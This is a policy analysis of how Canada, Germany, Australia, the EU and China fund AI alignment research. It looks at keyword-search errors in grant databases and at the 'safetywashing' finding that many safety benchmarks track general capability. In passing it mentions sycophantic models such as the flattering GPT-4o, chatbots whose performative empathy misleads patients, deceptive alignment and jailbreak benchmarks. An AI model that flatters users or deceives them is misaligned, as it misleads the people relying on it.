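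### Alignment within Canada's AI safety programme

That national programme, the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR, is about AI safety. The federal government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run it. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists risks ranging from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the programme would focus at first on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival.

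CIFAR still funded alignment research early on. It announced its first ten Catalyst Grants, worth C$100,000 each, eight weeks before the Alignment Project opened. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes one of them, Gillian Hadfield's "Advancing AI alignment through debate and shared normative reasoning". Hadfield is using debate to test and improve how well AI agents reason about social norms. UK AISI is also interested in debate, but mainly as a way for a human judge to find out what is true. Hadfield's project is about disagreements over what a system should do, which can persist even when people agree on every fact.

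CIFAR put Hadfield's grant under "Trustworthy & interpretable Large Language Models", so an analyst who went by the grant's title would classify it differently from one who went by the funder's heading. The same heading covers Yoshua Bengio's project on a guardrail that monitors AI agents. The project's title does not mention alignment, although the Alignment Project later funded similar work by his non-profit, LawZero.

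CIFAR's October 2025 call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. It listed "AI alignment" among Canadian CAISI's priority areas, alongside synthetic content and risk governance, and one of its four sections of suggested topics was titled "Ethics & value alignment".

The questions in that section are quite different from UK AISI's. They include what value alignment means in different cultures, how developers could put it into practice, and how the humanities could help researchers understand mismatches between an AI system's objectives and human values. CIFAR also included the effect of media coverage on whether people see advanced AI as legitimate, so a study of newspaper headlines could fit under "value alignment" without examining how any AI system behaves.

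The call named alignment as a topic but reserved no money for it. Applicants had to explain how their project addressed Canadian CAISI's priorities, but a proposal on deepfakes could do that as well as one on misaligned goals. CIFAR gave 35% of the marks for potential impact on society and 25% for originality and significance. The other criteria were the researchers' record, feasibility and the mix of disciplines on the team. The lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, so most of UK AISI's complexity theorists could not have led a proposal.

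CIFAR chose eight projects, two with "alignment" in the title (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). "Democratic alignment of large language models", led by Clemens Possnig and two colleagues, applies economic theory to whose preferences a model should follow. They plan to use methods including quadratic voting, in which the credits a voter uses on a question equal the square of the votes she casts on it. Someone with 16 credits could cast one vote on each of 16 questions, or four votes on the question she cares about most. The results would show how strongly people feel as well as which option they prefer. The team also wants to stop groups from manipulating the process.

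The other project is Michael Inzlicht's "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment". Alignment researchers normally use "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. In Davidson's description, the term refers to a medical chatbot whose show of caring makes patients or doctors trust it too much. That is a reasonable subject for an AI safety programme, and the chatbot might be misaligned with its patients, but the experiments are about how people react to empathy, not hidden goals.

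CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026, and four had "alignment" in their titles. A search for the word would find Inzlicht's study but miss three of the four projects that Canada funded through the Alignment Project.

The programme's larger grants are less closely related to alignment. CIFAR's first two Solution Networks receive C$700,000 each over two years. According to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025), they work on fake evidence in courts and dialect bias. The 2026 call for more networks had two streams, synthetic content and AI safety in the Global South. Memorial University's summary for its researchers, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, adds that CIFAR would not consider proposals that "focus solely on technical solutions" or mainly sought to advance a field of study. Much of the work the Alignment Project funded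 would have been ineligible on both grounds.

Canada may fund more alignment research in future. In June 2026 the federal government promised Canadian CAISI C$50 million as part of a national AI strategy, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The money should not be counted as alignment funding before the institute decides how to spend it.

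### The C$300 million for "safe-by-design" AI

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero for Scientist AI, which the Alignment Project had already funded as alignment research. In its announcement, LawZero (2026) called Scientist AI "safe-by-design" and did not use the word "alignment", but it still described a system without goals of its own that could act as a guardrail for other companies' models.

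The funding, up to C$300 million, is worth as much as £164 million at the exchange rate in the Canadian government's 2025 release, or six times the Alignment Project's total. It is also 300 times the C$1 million Canada pledged to that project, although Germany is paying an undisclosed part of the C$300 million. Counting only funding labelled "alignment" would include the C$1 million but wrongly leave out the C$300 million.

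But counting all C$300 million as alignment research would overstate the funding. LawZero plans to spend the money on computing infrastructure and a Berlin office as well as on scientists, and the figure is "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be lower. The ministers' statements were also largely about industry and national control over technology. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned "good jobs", and her German colleague Karsten Wildberger mentioned "technological sovereignty". A term like "safe-by-design" probably suits that argument better than a technical term would.

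LawZero is still concerned with alignment. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes its explanation that Bengio founded it partly in response to evidence of "goal misalignment" in the most advanced models.

### What Australia has contributed

Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, joined the Alignment Project's coalition in February 2026, according to UK AISI. Neither UK AISI nor DSIT has said how much the Australian institute gave.

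Australia gave at most £6.4 million, the total added by the new partners other than OpenAI, and probably gave much less. Some backers also provide computing power or expertise, so Australia's contribution may not have been entirely in cash.

It is also unclear whether Australia's money went to particular projects and, if so, which ones. CIFAR reserved its contribution for Canadians and named the four winners, but UK AISI only lists the Australian institute among the backers of the British-led fund. UK AISI and DSIT were describing only that fund, so Australia may or may not also run a funding call of its own.

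Australia has endorsed a programme with "alignment" in its title. This is good evidence that its officials accept the term, but little evidence of how they would define it, because Britain wrote the programme's rules.

### A European grant whose applicants chose the word

The EU's clearest case is alignAI, a network that trains doctoral students to work on large language models. Its full title, given in *value-ALIGNed socio-technical systems using large-language models (LLMs)* by the Swiss research institute Idiap, also includes "aligned". The network has 17 doctoral candidates and began in Munich in May 2025, according to *Kickstarting Responsible AI*, a report by IEAI, the ethics institute that hosted the launch.

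The money comes from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, an EU scheme for training researchers in which applicants can propose almost any subject. The word "alignment" therefore almost certainly came from the applicants, and the grant shows only that reviewers thought their proposal was good enough to fund. Showing that the EU wants alignment research as such would require a call in which the European Commission asks for it. The EU's research programme is large enough that such a call may well exist.

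The network defines alignment mainly in terms of values. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aims to identify relevant human values and build them into language models, with explainability and fairness as the guiding principles. Suppose a student finds that a chatbot used in schools marks essays more harshly when the writer is not a native speaker, and develops a training method that corrects this. That work would suit alignAI very well and meet CIFAR's definition of alignment, but it would probably fall outside the Alignment Project's two research questions, since unfair marking is not a threat to collective security.

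This difference could mislead anyone who uses CORDIS to compare countries. A search for "alignment" would find a project that uses the word in a recognised technical sense, but it would be wrong to conclude that the EU and Britain are funding the same research.

### China's call for "values and safety alignment"

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a government funder of basic research, took applications for a programme on generative AI in January 2024. Its guide for applicants, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南* ("Application guide for the special project on basic research in generative AI"), lists six research directions. The fourth is "research on values and safety alignment strategies for large models". The other five include more efficient training, automatic evaluation and models for particular industries.

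Under the fourth direction, NSFC asked for alignment techniques that fit human value preferences, work in new situations and withstand attack. It wanted applications of large models to become more harmless and more effective, and the alignment algorithms to be stable in training and reliable in use.

NSFC wanted researchers to achieve the "alignment and surpassing" of safety ethics and of reasoning ability. The phrase is hard to translate because *duiqi*, the Chinese word for alignment, can also mean drawing level with something. Here the phrase seems to mean that models should match people and then do better. If so, NSFC was using "alignment" partly to mean making models more capable.

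The guide mentions "human values" and "safety ethics" but does not define either or specify who should decide whose values the models follow. A project that trained a chatbot to refuse to give instructions for making poison would clearly fit, and one that trained it to give politically acceptable answers probably would too.

In the introduction to its call, NSFC says that the safety of what models generate needs to improve, but it does not mention deception, loss of control or systems that pursue their own goals. The call overlaps with UK AISI's question about designing systems that would not try to do dangerous things, but it concentrates on what models generate. The difference may be partly due to timing, because companies were only beginning to offer AI agents in early 2024.

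NSFC planned to fund six projects for one year at 500,000 yuan each. That was about £55,000 per project at the time, close to the smallest grants the Alignment Project normally made. If NSFC chose one project for each direction, alignment received a sixth of the 3 million yuan. But NSFC did not promise to divide the projects that way, and the ones it chose are not known.

Applicants needed a senior professional title and experience of basic research. Postdoctoral researchers and students could not apply. Applications were open for only five days. Hong Kong Baptist University told its staff about the call and its six research directions, and asked them to apply through its research institute in Shenzhen.

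Applicants had to name one of the six directions at the start of their proposals, so anyone with the proposals could sort them by the funder's own categories. This would make China's alignment projects unusually easy to count. UK AISI also made applicants choose a priority area, but every area on its list was supposed to be about alignment or control.

NSFC has used other terms since then. The statement of aims in its November 2024 call on data science and AI, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), refers to "reliable and controllable" frameworks for AI governance and safety. Alignment research may well have been eligible under that description.

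A larger NSFC programme has "explainable" and "generalizable" AI in its title. According to the introduction to CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, an English translation of one year's call, the programme also funds uses of AI in fields such as biology and materials science. Counting the whole programme as alignment would therefore be misleading.

But some of the basic research is very close to UK AISI's agenda, so the same experiment could count as "explainable AI" in Beijing and as alignment research in London. One aim in the programme's latest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), is to understand how deep learning models depend on hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. UK AISI's agenda also includes one of these settings, batch size.

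### Where the word appears

The table sorts the main cases by where "alignment" appears. Neither an "Unknown" entry nor a funder's absence from the table means that a search found nothing. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and other parts of the EU's research programme may have funding calls that use the term. The entry for LawZero is more certain, because the word does not appear in its full announcement.

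| Funding | Where "alignment" appears | Amount | A funded project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, through the Alignment Project | Programme title | C$1 million pledged | Jiang's work on rare failures |
| Australia, through the Alignment Project | Programme title | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada, 2025 Catalyst call | Listed topic | Up to C$140,000 per project | "Democratic alignment of large language models" |
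| China, 2024 generative AI call | Listed topic | 3 million yuan for six projects on all topics | Unknown |
| EU, doctoral training scheme | Only in the project's own name and description | Unknown; 17 doctoral candidates | alignAI |
| Canada and Germany, for LawZero | Nowhere in the announcement | Up to C$300 million | Scientist AI |

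## Can the word's other meanings send money to the wrong projects?

A proposal that uses "alignment" in another sense is unlikely to win an alignment grant, because reviewers read the proposals and can see what they are about. The word's other meanings can do much more damage when nobody reads the proposals, as when an analyst searches a database for "alignment" and adds up the results. The best-documented errors of this kind come from American keyword searches for research on diversity, not AI alignment. Even in those searches, other meanings of words probably caused only a small share of the mistakes.

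### What else "alignment" means in research funding

In biology, sequence alignment means lining up stretches of DNA or protein to see where they match. A geneticist might line up a mouse gene with the human version to find the parts that evolution has left unchanged. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers a program called BLAST (Basic Local Alignment Search Tool) for such comparisons. A proposal to speed up such a program could easily use "alignment" a dozen times.

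Ontology alignment means matching the vocabularies of two databases. If one hospital writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", someone has to tell the computer that the terms mean the same thing before it can combine the records.

Image-text alignment is closer to what alignment funders mean, because it is part of AI research. Developers train a model to represent a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" in similar ways, so that it can find pictures from descriptions. Most of this work aims to make models more capable. But a researcher might study why an image generator puts a cat on the table when the user asked for it under the table. Her project might count as alignment in both senses, because she is trying to make an AI system do what a person intends.

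The administrative sense is probably the most common in funders' own documents. UK AISI uses it in phrases that would suit a fund in any field. It requires research to "align with the objectives of the Alignment Project", told applicants that the fund "seeks alignment with stated research priorities", and wants budgets to show "alignment with the project's scope and objectives".

Project titles also use the word this way. One award from NSF, the US science funder, is called "Supporting Talent with Aligned Resources for STEM Students". It funds scholarships for 105 students at four colleges in Montana, according to the description quoted in *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, an Astral Codex Ten post on federal grants.

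"Alignment" can also mean agreement with a political position, as in the White House's proposed test of Chinese models. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, reported that many American researchers received form letters cancelling their grants after President Trump returned to office in 2025. The letters said the work no longer aligned with agency priorities, so a search of them for "aligned" would return only cancelled projects.

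### Could a homonym win an alignment grant?

A biologist would have to get past several checks to win money from the Alignment Project for sequence alignment. She might find the call by searching a funding website for "alignment", but its two research questions are about AI systems that endanger collective security, so she would probably notice her mistake within a few minutes. If she applied anyway, the form would ask her to choose a research area, and none of the eleven would fit her work.

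UK AISI does not mention a keyword filter in its description of the initial screening. Research sponsors then read the eligible outlines, and an AI expert would not confuse research on a mouse gene with research on misaligned AI systems. After an award, UK AISI normally pays only once the team has reported on its milestones, and the project's staff review a final report.

None of the nine Alignment Project grants described earlier funded work on another meaning of "alignment". Those nine are a minority of the winners, and funders or universities chose to publicise most of them, so a mistake of this kind among the other grants is still possible. For that to happen, though, the sponsor, the panel and the board would all have had to misunderstand what the project was about.

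Applicants' searches are more likely to cause missed opportunities. An American researcher who asked for alerts about calls containing "alignment" could hear about every programme that requires proposals to show "alignment with strategic priorities" and still miss AI Forge, which doesn't use the word in its title or the names of its research areas.

An automated filter could do more harm. Suppose a funder received 8,000 outlines and used software to discard any that did not contain "alignment". The software would keep a biologist's proposal that used the word in another sense, and it might discard one from a complexity theorist who wrote only about "debate" and "honest provers". Reviewers would quickly reject the biologist's proposal, but they couldn't rescue the theorist's because they would never see it.

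Experts are also less reliable when the two meanings are close. They would have no trouble with DNA alignment, but they could easily disagree about the image generator or the Canadian study of "deceptive alignment" in chatbots that seem to care about patients. They would understand these projects but disagree about where the category ends.

### How a keyword count goes wrong

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a country spends on AI alignment. She searches its grants database for "alignment" and gets 400 results, but only 40 are about AI alignment. The rest are about DNA, hospital vocabularies, strategic plans and so on. The search also misses 60 AI alignment grants that use terms like "scalable oversight" or "verifiable steerability" instead.

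Precision is the share of results that are correct, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. Recall is the share of all relevant grants that the search found, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. If every grant is worth £0.5 million, the analyst reports £200 million when the true figure is £50 million. Her total includes £180 million of irrelevant grants and misses £30 million of relevant ones.

Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the reported total to the true one. Here that is 40% divided by 10%, so the reported total is four times the true one.

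A bad search can also produce a good total. If the analyst removes 300 of the irrelevant grants and leaves the rest of her list alone, she has 100 grants worth £50 million, which is exactly right, but 60 of them have nothing to do with AI alignment. The list would be good enough for a minister who only wanted the total, but an official who used it to choose whom to invite to a conference would invite many geneticists.

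The 60 missing grants are invented, but a real search of titles for "alignment" would also miss grants, including three of the four Canadian ones in the Alignment Project. A whole-word search would also miss two of the project's other grants, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment* and *(Mis)aligned Preferences*. A search that also matched parts of words would find only the first of these two.

### What happened when US officials searched for keywords

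In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz published a report accusing NSF of funding projects that promoted diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist" ideas. His staff had searched grant descriptions for 699 terms, according to ProPublica. They identified 3,483 grants worth more than $2 billion. The search is useful evidence about keyword screening because several outsiders later read the grants it flagged.

Some of the errors came from terms with more than one meaning. ProPublica found a project on sensors for infectious diseases that the search had apparently picked up for repeatedly using "POC", which meant "point of care" rather than "people of color". House Science Committee Democrats listed other examples in a 2025 staff report, which is openly partisan but quotes the grant descriptions. The examples include a study of beetle horns as "highly diversified weapons", work on the energy "barriers" between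 states of a molecule, and an AI project on neural networks "biased" towards textures rather than shapes.

Cruz's staff tried to allow for words with several meanings. For example, they left research on the diversity of black holes off their list. According to the Democrats, they also left off any grant that mentioned a keyword only once. That rule filters out passing mentions but few homonyms, because a word that names a project's subject tends to recur, as "POC" did. A search that ignored single uses of "alignment" would still return nearly every grant for aligning DNA sequences.

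The staff read fewer than half of the flagged grants themselves and judged 2% of those to be mistakes. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten read 100 at random and thought 40 fitted Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. By his judgment, precision was 40%, or 60% if the borderline cases are included, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way. He was one person judging a politically contested category, but the gap between error rates of 2% and 40% is much too large to be chance, and probably comes from different ideas of what should count.

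About 90% of his false matches were ordinary scientific projects, such as a study of security flaws in battery-free devices, that included a sentence about outreach to women or minorities. Researchers had good reason to write such sentences, because the law requires NSF to consider a project's wider benefits to society and lists including more women and minorities in science as one of them. All other mistakes, including homonyms, made up only about four of the 100 grants. "Alignment" would probably produce more homonym errors than the average term on Cruz's list, because it has established technical meanings in several fields as well as an administrative one.

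Some matches came from text that the researchers had not written. For a project on flooding in Houston, ProPublica traced the likely keywords to NSF's own description of the funding programme, which also appeared in more than two dozen other grants on the list. Similarly, if an agency added a standard sentence to every record saying that the project "aligns with national priorities", a search for words beginning with "align" would return everything it had funded.

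NSF had been using similar keywords. In early 2025 its leaders told staff to review about 10,000 grants that contained at least one of them, according to House Science Committee Democrats. That April the agency cancelled hundreds of awards (Miller and Zimmer, 2025, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, New York Times). NSF later told a court that it had relied on Cruz's terms and an internal search tool, instead of assessing each grant, when it cancelled grants to University of California researchers, according to Higher Ed Dive.

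NSF did not tell the court which search term had led to each cancellation, so its list of cancelled grants doesn't show how many researchers lost money because of a homonym. NSF said it had not given the money to other projects, whereas the usual worry about an alignment fund is that it would pay for the wrong ones.

Panels of specialists read the full applications before NSF made any of these awards, and they presumably knew what "point of care" meant. This supports the view that experts catch homonyms that keyword searches miss, although the panels were judging scientific merit, not sorting grants by subject.

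### How researchers count AI safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown research centre CSET, tries to count AI safety research across the world's scientific literature. No standard definition existed, so ETO wrote its own, which covers research on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend "with minimal adverse side effects". Alignment with human values and intentions is one of the topics it includes, along with robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and several others.

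The definition excludes most research on protecting privacy in machine learning, so the hospital chatbot trained with differential privacy would not count, although it might have qualified under UK AISI's answers to applicants. It also excludes the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields, which would probably rule out ARIA's call for verified security software.

To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They wrote 83 simple rules, most of which looked for particular words, phrases or dates. They ran the rules on a larger set of articles and trained a model on the results. Any one rule could be wrong roughly a quarter of the time, but the model learned from all of them together, so a single ambiguous word mattered less than it would in a keyword search.

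ETO's *Documentation* gives the model's precision as 73.1% and its recall as 79.8%. CSET researchers used a similar model for cybersecurity. For papers on large language models and computer chips, they had a language model summarise each abstract in a sentence and then classify the summary. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports the error rates for those three subjects. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, which would be the ratio of each total to the true total if the error rates held for every paper.

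| Search | Precision | Recall | Error in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented search for "alignment" | 10% | 40% | 300% too high |
| AI safety papers (ETO) | 73% | 80% | 9% too high |
| Cybersecurity papers (Aiken and colleagues) | 80% | 75% | 6% too low |
| Language model papers (Aiken and colleagues) | 88% | 100% | 14% too high |
| Chip papers (Aiken and colleagues) | 86% | 73% | 15% too low |

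ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. At the error rates above, roughly 33,000 of those would be correct, and the model would have missed about 8,000 others. The total would be close to the true number of about 41,000, even though more than a quarter of the articles counted did not belong.

These rates depend on people's judgement of what AI safety is. When CSET researchers labelled 256 of the articles a second time, they agreed with the first label in only 75% of cases. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement between people.

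The rates may also be worse for grants, because alignment is much rarer in a general grant database than in the pool of articles ETO's staff labelled, which included safety-related conferences. NSF makes around 11,000 awards in an average year. Suppose 20 of them are about AI alignment, and a very good tool finds 16 of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would still return about 110 wrong grants, and its precision would be 13%.

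The number of alignment papers depends on the definition even when homonyms are not a problem. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer count posted on an effective altruism forum, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, including 457 on "alignment training", 657 on interpretability and 164 on scalable oversight. An analyst could report 457 alignment papers or, by including the other two subjects, 1,278. The post does not include an error rate for this classification.

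Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding, since one grant can lead to ten papers or none. The forum post partly connects papers to funding by searching them for the names of known funders and using a language model to check whether each mention was a real credit. It found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, but acknowledgements seldom give the size of a grant.

### Which remedies would help?

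A clear definition in the funding call helps applicants and reviewers, but it doesn't help an analyst who later searches a database of only titles and abstracts.

She could search for the phrase "AI alignment" instead of the single word. That would exclude nearly all the geneticists, but also researchers who wrote "aligning language models". If the phrase returned 32 grants and 30 were correct, precision would rise from 10% to 94%, but recall would fall from 40% to 30%. She would report £16 million instead of £50 million.

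Adding more terms would recover some of the missing grants, but the other names for this research also have other meanings. "AI control" could describe software that runs a chemical plant, and "debate" could be about politics. CSET's earlier study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, accepted missing some papers in order to include fewer irrelevant ones. It left out the keyword "distributional shift", a recognised safety problem in which a model meets conditions unlike its training data, because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning. Lists of terms also go out of date, and the US government's switch from "AI" to "SI" may soon be an example.

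Exclusion lists work well for fixed phrases such as "sequence alignment". The safest method is to delete the phrase from each grant's text and then search what remains. Discarding every grant that contains "strategic alignment" would exclude, for example, a study of deceptive AI whose abstract mentions the university's strategic alignment with local industry.

Reading the grants is fairly practical. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten read 100 abstracts in an hour, so the 400 results in the invented example would take about four hours. This would fix precision by removing irrelevant grants, but it would not fix recall, because the 60 missing grants are not among the results. The analyst would also have to read a random sample of the grants the search had not returned to estimate how many it had missed. At the same pace, one person could read all 11,000 of NSF's awards for a year in 110 hours,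 or about three working weeks. Deciding whether a theorem bears on AI alignment would take longer than this pace allows, and it would be sensible to have two people read at least some of the same grants and publish how often they disagreed.

Language models could do much of this reading, but someone has to check the results. ProPublica used an OpenAI model to go through all the descriptions on Cruz's list, and its reporters then read the projects they wrote about. The US Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to find diversity-related grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, and officials then cancelled them. ACLS (2026), a scholarly association that is suing to restore those grants, calls that process "flawed".

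The easiest remedy is for funders to record the subject when they make the award. If UK AISI published the research area each winner chose on the application form, and whether the project addressed the question about control or the one about design, analysts would not have to guess from the title. These labels would reflect UK AISI's definition of alignment, so anyone comparing countries would still have to check whether other funders defined it the same way.

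## Do broad labels pay for work that is not about alignment?

Broad labels probably pay for some work that is not about alignment, though it is hard to say how much. Scientists seldom change topic for one grant, so a broad label gives them a reason to describe their existing work in the funder's terms. But the same reluctance means that a narrow call for proposals would attract few newcomers.

A broad label can also lead a fund to pay for research that is new and honestly described but mainly makes models more capable. This could be worse than rewarding relabelling or paying for research that would have happened anyway, because the fund would be speeding up the technology whose risks it exists to reduce.

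### The case for a broad label

Nobody has solved alignment, so a funder that pays only for recognised approaches is betting that one of them will work. If a funder had defined alignment research a few years ago as work on training models with human ratings, it would have paid to refine the method that later produced the flattering version of GPT-4o. It would also have rejected a cryptographer's idea for checking a model's answers without ratings.

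The Alignment Project gave a similar reason for inviting researchers from many disciplines. This reason is a better argument for admitting many methods than for admitting many problems, because a funder can welcome cryptographers, economists and psychologists while requiring them all to work on the same threat. The two research questions came close to requiring this, but the broad wording on privacy and security in UK AISI's answers to applicants also widened the range of problems they could work on.

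### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls in which the NIH set money aside for research on a particular topic, such as brain tumours in children. Each call offered about $2–3 million in total. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fund topics on which the agency had no active grants, much as the Alignment Project focused on areas its staff thought underrated.

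Myers compared each call with the earlier publications of scientists who might have applied. His measure treats two documents as similar if both often use the same rare terms. Money and similarity both affected whether scientists applied, but similarity had a far larger effect. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

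From these choices, Myers estimated how much money would persuade a scientist to change topics. In one example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. She could test a dengue vaccine on them next, or move a little further from her current work and study a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimated that the second option would need about four times as much grant money to be equally attractive, even though most people outside the field would barely notice the difference between the two.

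*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that changing a scientist's research by 30% costs about $4 million, roughly three times the Alignment Project's normal maximum of £1 million.

The figure may be too high for alignment. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while a complexity theorist can change topic without buying anything. She still has to learn a new subject, but UK AISI excluded training and development from the costs the Alignment Project covered because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. So a newcomer had to cover most of the cost of switching herself, which made it tempting to propose something close to her existing work.

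Myers's results also support UK AISI's decision to write separate questions for economists, psychologists and complexity theorists. If scientists mostly apply to calls that resemble their past research, a call about "scalable oversight" will mostly attract people who already study it. Separate questions reduced how far each group had to move from its past research. An economist who already studies contracts, for example, could work on contracts for AI systems, which is a real but fairly small change of subject.

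### Do targeted grants cause new research?

Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. This is good evidence of additionality, but Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years.

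Most of the Alignment Project's grants are too short to expect researchers from other fields to move into alignment permanently. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the project's grants in general. An economist with six months of funding may produce a useful paper and then return to research on auctions.

*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. It compares how closely publications matched the text of each call for winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but the difference between winners and unsuccessful applicants was not statistically significant. The paper is a draft,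 so its results may have changed since.

This has two possible explanations. Writing a proposal may have given unsuccessful applicants ideas and collaborators, and they may then have found money elsewhere. If so, the call for proposals changed the direction of research even where the funder paid nothing. Or the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, in which case neither the call nor the money made much difference.

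Some of the movement may also have been only a change in vocabulary. A team that started to write "alignment" in its abstracts would look closer to an alignment call, even if its experiments had not changed.

### What happened under earlier umbrella terms

Other research labels covered many kinds of work before alignment did. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, studied "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research". They call these umbrella terms because each groups varied research together and connects it to something governments care about. They also briefly discuss "ageing research", which became its own category because governments worried about ageing populations. The UK's research councils planned to spend £486 million on it.

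Rip and Voß argue that such terms attract money that researchers can then use for their own purposes, which is the usual worry about relabelling. They argue that the terms also put pressure on researchers to show that their work is relevant, and that over time this can change what they study. If so, a project that starts as relabelling may become alignment work. For example, a specialist in image recognition who joins an alignment programme for the money might meet people who study deception and start to work on it herself.

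Broad labels can also protect weak ideas from scrutiny. In the 1990s, governments and cities invested in "information superhighway" projects. When projects failed, officials blamed local circumstances and funded more of them instead of questioning the original promise. An alignment funder could make the same mistake by treating every disappointing result as proof that the field needs more money.

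*Steering with big words* (2014), a study of nanotechnology programmes, describes policy terms such as "sustainability" and "responsible innovation" as concepts that nobody disputes but that people can interpret in many ways. Case studies like this one help explain why relabelling is tempting, but they cannot show what share of projects changed only their descriptions.

### When a more capable model looks like a safer one

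The worry about capability can be tested more directly by checking whether safety scores simply rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of models and many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They began with 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They calculated a single capability score from each model's results, using a statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings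 are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What researchers used it for | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62% |
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
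| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around a model's rules | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable. That makes it a good target for an alignment funder, because general capability work was not solving it.

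Ren and colleagues argue that grant applications are one cause of safetywashing because they give researchers an incentive to present capability research as safety research. That is plausible, but their data are about benchmarks, so the data do not show how often applicants do this.

There is also a good objection to judging alignment research by the correlations. QuALITY, for example, is a set of questions about long texts. A researcher studying oversight might use it to test whether people who have not read a text answer more questions correctly after watching two AI systems debate it. She would use the same AI system throughout and measure how much the debate helped. Better models would score higher on QuALITY itself, but that would not tell her whether debate works. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following rules such as keeping the model fixed once a benchmark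 becomes popular. They give the example of research on corrupted images, where early studies controlled for capability but later ones drifted away from doing so.

The study's tests of "alignment" were also narrow. In Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The flattering GPT-4o might have done well in such votes. The high correlations are therefore a stronger reason to distrust preference votes as a measure of alignment than to distrust research on deception or control.

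### What newer studies of benchmarks found

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and studies from 2026 point to a different problem: safety benchmarks often give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that those meant to test the same kind of capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to test the same kind of safety did not do so consistently. The paper does not take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as safety may have many separate parts.

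*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one of them, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The three benchmarks with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the study found no link between these three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. This is some evidence that the scores measured more than skill at those tasks, but a study of so few models could miss a weak link.

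Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. So a benchmark can be useful for measuring a specific behaviour even if it is a poor guide to safety in general.

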